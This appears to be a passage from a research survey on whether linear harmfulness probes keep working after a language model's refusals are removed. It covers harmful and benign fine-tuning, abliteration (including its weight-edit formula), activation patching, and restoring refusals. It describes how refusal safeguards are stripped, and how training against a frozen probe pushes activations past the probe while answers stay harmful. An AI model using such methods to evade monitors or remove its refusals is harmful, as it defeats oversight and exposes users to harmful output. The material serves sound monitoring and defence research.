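The fall has another possible explanation. Before fine-tuning, the models never wrote out their reasoning between special thinking markers. Afterwards, they did so in 46% of answers at 3B and 60% at 7B. About 40% of the answers with this reasoning were harmful, compared with 2% to 4% of those without it. If the model's compliance is determined during this reasoning, a probe at the end of the prompt reads the activations too early to detect it.

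The model's written reasoning provides some more direct evidence of recognition, since it doesn't depend on a probe. In 67% of the harmful answers that used written reasoning, the model explicitly mentioned safety or ethics and then went on to help.

The effect is also fragile. The same kind of training didn't increase the share of harmful answers in Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B, and in Gemma it fell from 12.7% to 5.0%.

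### Drift of the refusal direction

Zhu and colleagues reversed the damage by penalising activation movement during training along a direction that separates refusals from compliant answers. Harmful answers returned to 10.0% at 3B and 11.3% at 7B. Movement along a refusal-related direction therefore seems to affect behaviour, even when the training data is harmless.

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B for ten passes over a mixture of about 6,700 reasoning examples and 10,000 Alpaca conversations. At several points during training, they recomputed the refusal direction and measured its cosine similarity to the original. The direction drifted in all three models, most sharply during the first pass.

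They also measured refusal. The average success rate of attacks rose from 6% to 61% in Llama-2, from 6% to 71% in Llama-3 and from 19% to 69% in Qwen2. Most of these attacks were jailbreaks, though. On plain harmful requests from AdvBench, the average harmfulness of Llama-2's answers rose only from 1.03 to 2.02 on a 1-to-5 scale, so the model had not simply stopped refusing.

To test whether drift causes the loss of refusals, Du and colleagues recorded each training token's original projection onto the refusal direction, z₀ = r̂·x, and penalised any change from it:

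total loss = usual training loss + α Σ |z − z₀|

The sum runs over layers and answer tokens, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Applying a strong penalty early in training cut the success rate in Llama-2 from 61% to 20% without hurting its performance on the reasoning task. This supports a causal link, but the penalty also stops activations from moving along an unchanged direction, so we can't conclude from the improvement that rotation in particular was the cause.

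Du and colleagues recomputed the refusal direction at each checkpoint and didn't test a frozen probe. The drift they found is the same kind of quantity as the rotation that Tsatsos measured, where angles of up to 35 degrees reduced the frozen probe's performance very little. This drift doesn't contradict the successful transfers, because an old direction can still separate the prompts after the recomputed one has moved far from it.

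*RefusalGuard* also reports drift and rising attack success, but those results come from fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on ten harmful examples. This is a deliberate attack, so they are not evidence about benign data.

Drift in the refusal direction is not a reliable sign that refusals are disappearing. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three benign tasks in a row: code generation, German summarisation and science questions. In a second version, they mixed in 500 safety examples (350 refusals of harmful requests and 150 helpful answers to harmless ones). They measured refusal on 60 harmful prompts and recomputed the refusal direction at the end. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it and gives the distance between the harmful and harmless means along the original direction, as a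 share of what it was before training.

| Model and training | Harmful prompts refused | Cosine with the original direction | Length relative to the original | Gap along the original direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before | 72% | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral, benign tasks | 15% | 0.74 | 72% | 53% |
| Mistral, benign tasks and safety examples | 99% | 0.72 | 84% | 61% |
| Llama, before | 97% | 1 | 100% | 100% |
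| Llama, benign tasks | 64% | 0.89 | 88% | 78% |
| Llama, benign tasks and safety examples | 100% | 0.83 | 91% | 75% |

Fine-tuning on safety examples turned the direction slightly further from the original in both models, even though the resulting models refused almost everything. The gap along the original direction also shrank by similar amounts whether refusals became rarer or more common. Much of the loss for a frozen difference-of-means probe would therefore come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the change in refusals.

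Of the models in these benign studies, the Mistral model that refused only 15% of harmful prompts comes closest to having lost its refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado didn't apply a frozen probe to it, but the gap between the mean scores allows a rough estimate. If the spread of scores around each mean stayed the same, a frozen probe with an AUROC of 0.95 before fine-tuning would fall to about 0.81 on this model and about 0.90 on the Llama model trained only on benign tasks. If the spread shrank along with the gap, the loss would be smaller. Both estimates are in or near the range of 0.824 to 0.942 that Lee and colleagues found on new prompts after a deliberate attack.

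## Which layers keep the signal

The choice of layer strongly affects how well a harmfulness probe works after an attack. In most of the checkpoints with layer-by-layer results, probes on early layers kept more of their accuracy than probes on later ones. However, copying clean activations into a compromised model has no effect on refusals at early layers, but abruptly restores them somewhere past the first third of the network.

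### Probe accuracy by depth

Lee and colleagues compared probes at four depths in checkpoints fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples. At some layers, almost all harmful prompts score below the clean model's threshold, so resetting the threshold on benign prompts to target a 5% false-positive rate makes the differences between layers easier to see. The table gives accuracy on 200 harmful and 100 benign prompts, with ranges over three runs.

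| Depth | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (layer 9, or 14 in Qwen) | 0.81–0.89 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.84–0.94 |
| 45% (layer 14, or 21 in Qwen) | 0.79–0.87 | 0.88–0.91 | 0.81–0.92 |
| 60% (layer 19, or 28 in Qwen) | 0.69–0.77 | 0.72–0.75 | 0.45–0.73 |
| 75% (layer 24, or 36 in Qwen) | 0.72–0.74 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.76–0.83 |

If the false-positive rate on the test prompts is also 5%, an accuracy of A means the probe caught (3A − 0.95)/2 of the harmful prompts. By that formula, the OLMo probe caught at least 96% of them at layer 9 and only 47% to 58% at layer 24. The Llama probe caught 74% to 86% at layer 9 and 60% to 64% at layer 24. The Qwen probe instead did worst at layer 28 and recovered much of the loss by layer 36.

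The clean models show no such decline. When Lee and colleagues fitted new probes on clean OLMo-2-7B and scored them by cross-validation, the AUROC rose from 0.946 at layer 9 to 0.976 at layer 24. In clean Llama, it was 0.958 at layer 9 and between 0.965 and 0.972 at the three deeper layers. In both models, layer 9 therefore had the least accurate probe before the attack and the most accurate one after it. The figures from before and after the attack use different measures, and those from after it come from the prompts on which the frozen probe was fitted. Even so, the reversal suggests that the attack caused the decline.

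Part of the decline comes from the reset itself. Lee and colleagues also used the test labels to find the highest accuracy that any threshold could reach. At OLMo's layer 9 this must be at least 0.96, since the reset reached that. At one of OLMo's two deeper layers it was 0.87 to 0.90, although the reset never got above 0.75 at either. The deeper probe still ranked the prompts fairly well, but a threshold set for 5% false positives missed many harmful prompts that a looser one would have caught. Qwen's ranking declined more, with a best possible accuracy of 0.77 to 0.86 at one of its two deeper layers. In Tulu-3-8B-DPO, the best possible accuracy was 0.90 to 0.92 at one layer and 0.84 to 0.88 at another.

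The pattern across layers is less clear after ordinary fine-tuning. Duan tested frozen probes at six depths, from layer 4 to layer 24, and found that LoRA lowered their AUROC at most depths. The largest drops were around the middle layers after QLoRA, which trains a LoRA adapter on a quantized model. Quantization alone had almost no effect at any depth. Duan's curves average four kinds of monitor, so the harmfulness probes alone could show a different pattern.

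Duan attributes the large drops in AUROC to particular combinations of monitor and layer, and separately trained adapters tended to damage the same combinations. Of the combinations where AUROC fell by at least 0.05 after either LoRA or QLoRA, about three quarters fell that far after both. Which layers are fragile probably depends on what the probe is meant to detect.

### Finding where refusal comes back

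Probe accuracy shows how much information about harm remains at a layer. It doesn't show whether the model could still refuse from there. For that, Lee and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces one model's activations at a layer with another's and checks how the behaviour changes. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Give the clean and the compromised model the same harmful prompt.
2. At one chosen layer, overwrite the compromised model's residual stream with the clean model's, at every token of the prompt. The compromised model's remaining layers then run as usual.
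3. Let the compromised model choose the next word, give that word to both models, and overwrite the same layer again. Continue in this way to the end of the answer.
4. Count how often the answers refuse, then repeat the whole procedure at another layer.

The overwritten vectors contain everything that the later layers receive, so patching at layer ℓ is equivalent to running the clean model up to layer ℓ and the compromised model from there on. Without a patch, the compromised model almost never refuses. A patch at the last layer gives the clean model's refusal rate. Lee and colleagues define the transition depth as the shallowest tested layer at which patching produces at least half that rate.

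Patching more often compares two prompts in one model. For example, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) replaces a harmful prompt's activations at one layer with a harmless prompt's, then measures how far this shifts the model from its most probable refusal token towards its most probable compliance token. This locates the layers that matter for refusal in that model, whereas patching between checkpoints locates the depth from which the fine-tuned layers can still produce a refusal.

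Refusals return suddenly as the patch moves deeper. In one set of Llama models fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, patching at layer 12 gave refusal rates of 0% to 5%, and patching at layer 15 gave 77% to 91%. The jump is so steep that the transition falls at layer 15 in all three runs whether the threshold is a quarter, half or three quarters of the ceiling.

The next table gives the mean transition depth as a fraction of the network, for each number of harmful training examples. A dash means that no attack with that many examples succeeded.

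| Checkpoint | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | – | – | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| OLMo-2-7B | – | – | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | – | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

In every checkpoint, the transition is deeper at 100 examples than at the smallest dose that worked. This is weaker evidence of a dose effect than it looks, because the six checkpoints come from four lineages, and all four would move deeper by chance one time in sixteen. Lee and colleagues also patched only eight layers per model in this test, three to five layers apart, and Tulu's increase is two layers. Llama's depth of 0.53 corresponds to layer 17, with a standard deviation across runs of more than three layers.

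### What the patch carries

A patch might restore refusals only because the inserted activations disrupt the compromised model so badly that it defaults to a stock apology. Lee and colleagues tested this on Llama by patching in clean activations from either another harmful prompt or a benign one. The table gives the refusal rates over three runs.

| Source of the clean activations | Layer 10 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 23 | Layer 27 |
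|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same prompt | 0% | 15–75% | 90–95% | 95–97% | 93–95% |
| Another harmful prompt | 0% | 15–47% | 47–55% | 47–57% | 90–95% |
| A benign prompt | 0–3% | 5–10% | 0–7% | 0–3% | 0% |

Activations from a benign prompt restored almost no refusals at any layer, which rules out general confusion as the cause. Activations from another harmful prompt restored them about half the time in the middle layers and nearly always at layer 27. Lee and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on the kind of prompt the activations come from and whether they match the request.

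The patches also show that a probe can detect harmfulness in activations that don't lead to a refusal. A probe separates harmful from harmless prompts well at layer 9 of clean Llama, yet copying clean activations into the compromised model at layer 10 restored no refusals. At layer 19 of the compromised model, a frozen probe ranked familiar prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.892 while the model complied. Copying in clean activations at layer 18 made the compromised layers above refuse at least 90% of the time.

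The upper layers can therefore still turn a clean state into a refusal, and the compromised state lacks something required for refusal. Patching can't identify what is missing because it replaces the whole state. By layer 18, the clean model may already have converted its harm signal into a refusal signal, in which case the patch would contain both. The result is consistent with Guo and colleagues' view that fine-tuning damages the connection between harm and refusal, but it doesn't prove it.

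When Lee and colleagues froze Llama's layers 0 to 17 and repeated the attack, refusals still vanished and the transition moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28, so the transition does not mark a fixed site of refusal.

The transition doesn't consistently match the probe results either. In Llama and OLMo-2-7B, probe accuracy drops between layers 14 and 19, which are on either side of the transition. In Qwen, however, the worst probe is at layer 28, below the transition at layer 31, and the probe above the transition is more accurate.

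### Accumulated change

One possible reason why early probes survive better is that the effects of fine-tuning build up with depth. Let g be what a clean layer adds to the residual stream, g′ what the fine-tuned layer adds, and δ the change in the activation. Then

δ_ℓ = δ_{ℓ−1} + g′_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1} + δ_{ℓ−1}) − g_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1})

Each layer passes on the changes that fine-tuning has made to the activations it receives and adds more, because both its weights and its input differ from those in the original model. Later layers could cancel some of these changes, but the training loss does not specifically favor this. A probe at layer 9 reads activations affected by the altered weights of about ten layers, compared with about 25 for a probe at layer 24.

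Measurements on other models support this. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) fine-tuned guard models, which classify content as safe or unsafe, on the harmless Alpaca dataset. The models' activations changed most in the last 35% of the layers and very little in the first half. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (2025) found a similar pattern in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. After fine-tuning on a summarisation task, the routing of harmful prompts to sub-networks had changed much more in the upper layers. Neither result comes from a harmfulness probe, so it is an inference that probes work less well in the layers that change more.

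A large movement in a model's activations does not necessarily harm a probe, because movement at right angles to the probe's direction leaves its score unchanged. The size of the movement can also be a poor guide to behaviour. *Safety Anchor* (2026) trained a model on harmful examples while tightly limiting how far its activations could move. The model still became harmful, with less movement than ordinary benign training causes.

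*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* provides a stronger objection. Its probes used fairly deep layers, typically 53% to 83% of the way through the network. Distillation on about 800,000 examples should have produced far more accumulated change than fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, yet the probes' AUROC hardly fell. Depth alone therefore can't explain the losses after harmful fine-tuning. Either the kind of training must matter or the choice of tokens must, since these probes averaged over tokens at the end of the prompt.

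Qwen's recovery at layer 36 also fits poorly with this explanation, which predicts that the deepest probe should do worst. In two smaller Qwen models fine-tuned on reasoning data, Zhu and colleagues compared how much each layer's activations had changed on harmful and on harmless prompts. The ratio peaked at layers 20 to 26 of the 3B model, where it reached 2.27, and at layers 15 to 19 of the 7B model, where it was 1.25 to 1.50. Both bands begin a little past the middle of the network, as does layer 28 of Qwen2.5-14B. Fine-tuning damages a probe's ranking when it shifts activations differently on harmful and harmless prompts, so Qwen models may have a vulnerable band there, but this is a guess because the training data and model sizes differ.

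### Wording in the early layers

The other explanation is that probes on early layers rely more on how a prompt is worded. A model needs information about the wording to answer a request, so fine-tuning is unlikely to disrupt it. A probe that uses this information could stay accurate after an attack, but that would be weak evidence that the model recognises harm.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, provide the most relevant evidence. They fitted probes at every layer of two chat models that nobody had attacked, using two sets of English prompts. The easy set paired harmful requests from AdvBench with ordinary Alpaca instructions. The hard set was XSTest, whose safe prompts use the same alarming words as its unsafe ones. Prompt length alone partly separated harmful from safe prompts in the easy set (AUROC 0.688) but was almost useless on the hard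 set (0.534).

| Model | Best layer, easy prompts | Best layer, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (28 layers) | 13 | 23 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B (32 layers) | 3 | 20 |

Balani and Panda suggest that recognising a real concept takes more computation than detecting a surface cue. The exact layers that worked best on the easy prompts are weak evidence, because the best AUROC was 1.000 and many layers may have tied for it. The late layers that worked best on the hard prompts are more informative, and they are consistent with the best layers on XSTest in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*.

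Applying this to compromised models is an inference. Lee and colleagues' prompts fall somewhere between the two sets, since a classifier using only word counts separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones moderately well. The clean layer 9 probes did clearly better than that classifier, so even at that depth they used information beyond word counts. That information could still be phrasing or topic.

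After harmful training, later layers can be better than early ones for detecting some kinds of harm. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six narrow sets of harmful data, such as bad medical advice, then fitted probes to detect whether the model's own answer is harmful. These probes worked best around layers 32 to 48 of 64, including when the researchers moved a probe from one fine-tuned model to another. The result doesn't contradict the early-layer advantage, because these probes judged answers rather than requests and none of them came from the clean model, but it suggests that the advantage may be specific to prompts.

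The evidence for accumulated change is more direct, because several studies measured larger changes in later layers, but this explanation doesn't account for Qwen or the distilled models. The wording explanation is plausible but largely untested on compromised models. Both could be true. Testing frozen probes from each layer on XSTest prompts, before and after an attack, would help separate them. If early probes keep working because they rely on wording, they should do poorly on XSTest even before the attack. If they keep working because fine-tuning changes early layers less, they should be about as accurate after the attack as before. The answer matters to an operator choosing a layer for a monitor, because an early probe that withstands fine-tuning may also flag harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process.

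## Removing refusal by editing weights, and restoring it

Harmful fine-tuning removes a model's refusals but also changes its activations in other ways, and either could explain why a probe gets worse. Abliteration is a useful comparison because it removes refusals by editing the weights directly, without training. If probes still work after abliteration, losing refusals does not by itself erase the harmfulness signal.

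### The edit

Abliteration starts from the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) gives the edit as

W ← W − λ r̂ r̂ᵀ W

The edit changes every matrix W that writes to the residual stream. For an input x, W originally writes r̂ᵀWx along the refusal direction, where r̂ is that direction scaled to length one. After an edit of strength λ, it writes (1 − λ) times as much, so λ = 1 removes this component entirely. The rest of the output, which is orthogonal to r̂, stays the same. For example, if r̂ is (1, 0) and λ = 1, a matrix that used to write (3, 2) now writes (0, 2).

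After a complete edit, a difference-of-means probe whose weight vector is r̂ would give every prompt the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5, no better than chance. Probing an abliterated model therefore tests whether other directions also distinguish harmful from harmless prompts.

Removing the refusal direction can also damage unrelated abilities, because the direction contains part of the mean activation on harmless prompts. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites an earlier comparison of abliteration tools in which changes in accuracy on school mathematics ranged from +1.5 to −18.8 percentage points.

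### Probes on abliterated models

In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Isaac Llorente-Saguer compared the base, chat and abliterated versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen3.5-0.8B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. A third party had publicly released the abliterated versions. Each probe's input was the maximum of each activation entry across all prompt tokens. The prompts had no chat template, so that base and chat models received the same input.

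Llorente-Saguer fitted the probes on 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, after removing the final punctuation because AdvBench prompts end in a full stop and Alpaca prompts usually don't. The test prompts included two other harmful datasets and the safe but alarming prompts from XSTest.

According to Llorente-Saguer, probes refitted on the abliterated models came within 0.003 AUROC of those on the chat models. For the most accurate kind of probe, the losses were tiny, but two exceeded 0.003. AUROC changed by −0.007 in Qwen2.5, −0.005 in Qwen3.5, +0.003 in Llama and −0.001 in Gemma. The average change is −0.0025, so the reported 0.003 may be an average.

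The study also includes the stricter frozen test, which applies the chat model's difference-of-means direction unchanged to the abliterated model. In the table, "caught" is the share of harmful prompts detected at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Model | Angle between the two directions | AUROC: chat | AUROC: abliterated, frozen | AUROC: abliterated, refit | Caught: chat | Caught: abliterated, frozen | Caught: abliterated, refit |
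|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 21° | 0.975 | 0.963 | 0.961 | 0.643 | 0.516 | 0.510 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 11° | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.984 | 0.821 | 0.797 | 0.785 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 42° | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.827 | 0.749 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 26° | 0.979 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.751 | 0.691 | 0.712 |

The frozen probe lost at most 0.012 AUROC and did about as well as a refitted one, although the directions had rotated by 11 to 42 degrees. In the 2, 4 and 9 billion parameter versions of Qwen3.5, it lost at most 0.002. The share of harmful prompts caught fell further, by 0.02 to 0.13, but each figure is uncertain by about 0.1 either way. Llorente-Saguer set a new 1% threshold for each model, so the results don't show whether the chat model's threshold would still work.

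The one large failure came from chat training. When Llorente-Saguer applied a probe from the base version of Gemma-3 to the chat version, it caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, while the chat version's own probe caught 75.1%. The difference in AUROC was much smaller, 0.922 compared with 0.979. The base and chat directions were 73 degrees apart, compared with 17 to 39 degrees in the other three families. Removing refusals can't have caused the failure, because abliteration starts from the chat model, and the chat model's probe still caught 69.1% afterwards. It's unclear why Gemma differs. The successful transfers in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* involved only Qwen and Llama models, so they don't show that a base-model probe is safe to use on other families.

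Probes on the last token may be less robust to abliteration. When Llorente-Saguer removed the refusal direction from the four chat models' activations, new probes that used the maximum over tokens had nearly the same AUROC as before, but new last-token probes lost between 0.19 and 0.40. Llama's fell the most, from 0.999 to 0.601. The paper also reports 0.813 for Llama after what appears to be the same procedure, so the size of the loss is uncertain, though it was substantial in every model. Lee and colleagues' probes read the last token, but Llorente-Saguer did not test last-token probes on the abliterated models.

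### Moral content after abliteration

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Orion Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The refusal rate fell from 0.25 to 0.00, while a linear probe for moral content kept an accuracy of 1.0. The model's score on a moral-judgment task fell only from 0.75 to 0.73.

That probe separates moral from neutral text, using sources such as short moral stories and fables. It doesn't measure whether a request is harmful, and a neutral question about chemistry can be more dangerous than a story about theft. The probe also scored 100% at all 25 training checkpoints that Reblitz-Richardson examined, so the test is easy enough that it could miss a partial loss.

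In the same paper, Reblitz-Richardson computed a refusal direction on the base model from the same two groups of prompts and compared it with the chat model's. The cosine similarity was only 0.155, although each direction was highly reproducible across different halves of the prompts. Chat training therefore seems to create most of the refusal direction. If the harmfulness signal comes from pretraining, an edit could remove what chat training added and leave that signal in place, which would help explain why removing refusal might do so little damage.

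Abliteration lowered the AUROC of Llorente-Saguer's frozen probes by at most 0.012, while harmful fine-tuning lowered that of Lee and colleagues' probes by roughly 0.02 to 0.15 on new prompts. Like the results for benign fine-tuning, this suggests that much of the damage comes from the fine-tuning and not from the loss of refusals. But the comparison is loose, because the two studies used different tokens, prompts and model sizes. To settle the question, someone would need to abliterate one copy of a checkpoint, fine-tune another, and apply the same frozen probe to both.

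### Training a model against a harmfulness probe

Restoring safe behaviour provides another kind of evidence. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (ICML 2026) and its September 2026 follow-up, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, tried to make models safe again using only a probe's scores.

The follow-up started with two models that answered harmful requests. One was an abliterated Llama 3 8B Instruct, and the other was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which never had refusal training. The researchers fitted a linear probe on 750 harmful and 750 benign answers. Unlike the probes discussed so far, it scores the tokens of the answer, with z = w·h + b at layer 19. At each training step, the model answered eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and a LoRA update reduced

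(1/T) Σₜ max(0, 1 + z(hₜ)) + β KL(p₀ ‖ p)

where T is the number of answer tokens. A token that scores 2 contributes 3 to the first sum, and a token at −1 or below contributes nothing. The second term measures how far the model's predictions p on ordinary instructions have moved from the original predictions p₀, and β sets its weight. The training data contain no example of a refusal.

The researchers froze the probe in one version and, in another, trained it further on the model's current activations after every update. With the frozen probe, the activations shifted across the probe's boundary, so the first term fell to zero while the answers stayed harmful.

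The table shows the results for single linear probes and for sets of 16 non-linear ones. Harm is the average grade, from 0 to 1, of the answers to 40 harmful prompts. AUROC is for a new linear probe fitted after training, at its best layer.

| Training signal | Mistral: harm | Mistral: new probe's AUROC | Llama: harm | Llama: new probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
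| One frozen linear probe | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| One updated linear probe | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 16 frozen non-linear probes | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 16 updated non-linear probes | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.87 |

With updated probes, Llama became about as harmless as the original Llama 3 8B Instruct (which scores 0.09) or somewhat less so. The new probe detected harmfulness about equally well however the model behaved, with an AUROC of 0.88 for a Mistral that still gave harmful answers and 0.87 for one that almost never did.

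These new probes classify answers taken from a dataset and, like any refit probe, may rely on wording. In one example, the retrained Llama turned a request about a bomb into a dessert recipe, and the new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers take this as a sign that the harmful concept remains detectable, but a probe that detected only alarming words would also score "bomb" highly.

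The training reduced harm but barely restored explicit refusals. With updated probes, they made up at most 1% of the answers to harmful prompts. The models instead reinterpreted the request, as in the dessert recipe, or gave answers that looked compliant but were useless. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* calls the reinterpretations soft refusals. Many answers, especially from Mistral, were broken text.

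The models also refused at most 6% of the safe but alarming prompts in XSTest. They rarely refused even harmful requests openly, so this low rate is weak evidence that they distinguish harmful requests from safe ones. The test also might not count changing the subject on a safe question as a refusal.

### Attacking the restored models

The researchers next abliterated the restored models. Harm scores changed by −0.03 to +0.07 in the models trained with continuously updated probes, whereas the same attack raised the original Llama 3 8B Instruct's score from 0.09 to 0.76. These small changes are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear, because the attack searches for the edit that leaves the fewest refusals, and a model that avoids harm by changing the subject has few refusals to remove.

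Fine-tuning was much more damaging. The follow-up fine-tuned four restored Llama models and the original chat model on 400 conversations. The share of harmful conversations ranged from 0% to 100%. The table compares the original with the model trained against 16 updated probes.

| Conversations in the attack | Original Llama 3 8B Instruct | Restored with 16 updated probes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.11 | 0.09 |
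| All benign | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| 20% harmful | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| All harmful | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Further training on benign conversations alone undid the restoration in this model and the other three, but left the original model's refusals intact. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that the restoration may have been easy to override because it was a small LoRA update on top of an abliterated model. They graded only the answers, so the experiment doesn't show what happened to the harmfulness signal.

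### Amplifying the original refusal direction

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, strengthened refusals without any training. They edited matrices in one layer of the fine-tuned model with

W′ = W + α r₁ r₁ᵀ Π W

where r₁ is the refusal direction of the original chat model and α sets the strength. The matrix Π keeps only the part of the output that is most active on harmful prompts. Without Π, this is the abliteration formula with the sign reversed, and it multiplies whatever the matrix writes along r₁ by 1 + α|r₁|².

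The edit amplifies a signal that the layer already produces. If the layer wrote equally along r₁ for a bomb recipe and a soup recipe, the edit would strengthen both outputs equally. The edit can make the model refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones only if the layer's output along r₁ still differs between them after fine-tuning.

Chhabra and colleagues tested the method on public versions of Llama-2-7b-chat and Gemma-2-9b-it that other developers had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that each model answered before and after the edit, and the change in refusals of 1,000 harmless Alpaca prompts.

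| Model | General harmful prompts answered | Harmful prompts from its own field answered | Change in false refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medicine | 0 → 0 | 28.78 → 11.56 | +0.2 |
| Llama-2, law | 0 → 0 | 17.0 → 6.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama-2, finance | 0 → 0 | 8.45 → 7.05 | +0.1 |
| Gemma-2, medicine | 1 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.44 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-2, finance | 21 → 0 | 71.83 → 7.04 | +1.3 |

Four of the five models still refused nearly all general harmful requests before the edit, so they had not lost their refusals the way Lee and colleagues' models had. The Gemma finance model, which comes closest, answered 72% of harmful finance questions before the edit and 7% afterwards, with few new refusals of harmless prompts.

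The edit worked better with the original model's direction than with one recomputed from the fine-tuned model. Chhabra and colleagues tested a simpler version of the edit, without Π, on the medical Llama by attacking the model with optimised strings of text. The attack succeeded 31% of the time without an edit, 25% with the recomputed direction and 4% with the original one. The later layers could evidently still use the old direction, which fits the patching result that fine-tuned upper layers produce refusals when given suitable activations.

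Fine-tuning had nonetheless weakened the signal. At layer 13 of the medical Llama, harmful and harmless activations were less separated along the original direction, the recomputed one and a third direction fitted on separate prompts. The layer also added about a quarter less along the refusal direction. Almost none of that drop came from the layer's own weights, so the cause was the activations arriving from earlier layers. This is consistent with the idea that changes accumulate with depth. The model still refused every general harmful prompt.

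### What a successful restoration implies

Refusals can return without the model distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Chhabra and colleagues also added a refusal direction to the activations on every prompt, which raised false refusals by an average of 94 percentage points across the five models. For restored refusals to be evidence that the distinction survived, the model must refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones.

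The weight edit meets that condition on Alpaca prompts. It also involves no gradient updates that could teach the model a new distinction, although Chhabra and colleagues used harmful prompts to choose Π and tuned α for each model. Training against updated probes is weaker evidence because it uses hundreds of harmful and harmless prompts, which may teach the model a distinction it had lost. In both cases, the model could be distinguishing prompts by their wording. Alpaca prompts rarely sound dangerous, so a model that reacted only to alarming words could pass the false-refusal test.

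Restoring refusal also does not show that an old monitor would still work, because the updated linear probes in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* had to keep rotating as the activations changed.

A failed restoration doesn't show that the signal has gone, either. The same study trained the abliterated Llama on 750 pairs of benign and harmful answers with an ordinary preference method, and the harm score fell only from 0.76 to 0.52, or to 0.59 with 5,000 pairs. Yet before this training, a new linear probe could separate harmful from benign answers in that model with an AUROC of 0.89. The weight edit can also fail while the signal remains. In a completely abliterated model, r₁ᵀW is zero, so amplifying it would change nothing, even if every other direction still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

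## Whether the probe detects recognised harm or only the wording of prompts

A frozen probe that still works on a compromised model detects some difference between harmful and harmless prompts that fine-tuning left in place. That difference may be the model's recognition that a request is harmful. It may also be the request's topic, which models learn to represent in pretraining, or just its wording. Training on a hundred harmful examples doesn't change the test prompts or push the model to stop representing their topics. All three explanations therefore predict that the probe will keep much of its AUROC, and further controls are needed to tell them apart.

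### Harm, topic and wording

It is harmless to ask how to kill a Python process or how investigators identified the poison in a famous murder case. A probe that detects alarming words may flag both questions, while one that detects dangerous topics should flag only the question about poison. A probe that detects harm should flag neither, but it should flag a harmful request phrased in innocent words.

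The first evidence for recognition is that chat models can tell safe prompts from harmful ones when asked. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked three clean chat models whether prompts were safe, and the models classified between 96.5% and 100% of each dataset correctly. Zhu and colleagues' Qwen models, whose refusals had been weakened, often mentioned safety or ethics in their written reasoning and then helped anyway, which hints that they recognised harm too. A model that can state that a request is harmful must represent this somewhere, and a probe might find it.

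The explanation that the probe detects a prompt's topic requires fewer assumptions than the explanation that it detects recognised harm. A model has to represent what a text is about to predict the next word of a chemistry manual or a crime novel. It needs the same information to answer a dangerous request competently, which is what harmful fine-tuning trains it to do. It can do both without representing whether a request is acceptable.

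The explanation that the probe detects only the wording of prompts requires the fewest assumptions. The residual stream starts as the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, so a linear probe can recover information about the words from any model, even an untrained one.

A model's activations can't contain information about a prompt that the prompt lacks. *Before the Choice* (2026), a framework for studying what models represent before a decision, therefore includes comparison with the input in its definition of what is being measured. For harmfulness probes, the obvious comparison is with a classifier that uses only the prompt's text.

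### What a word counter can do

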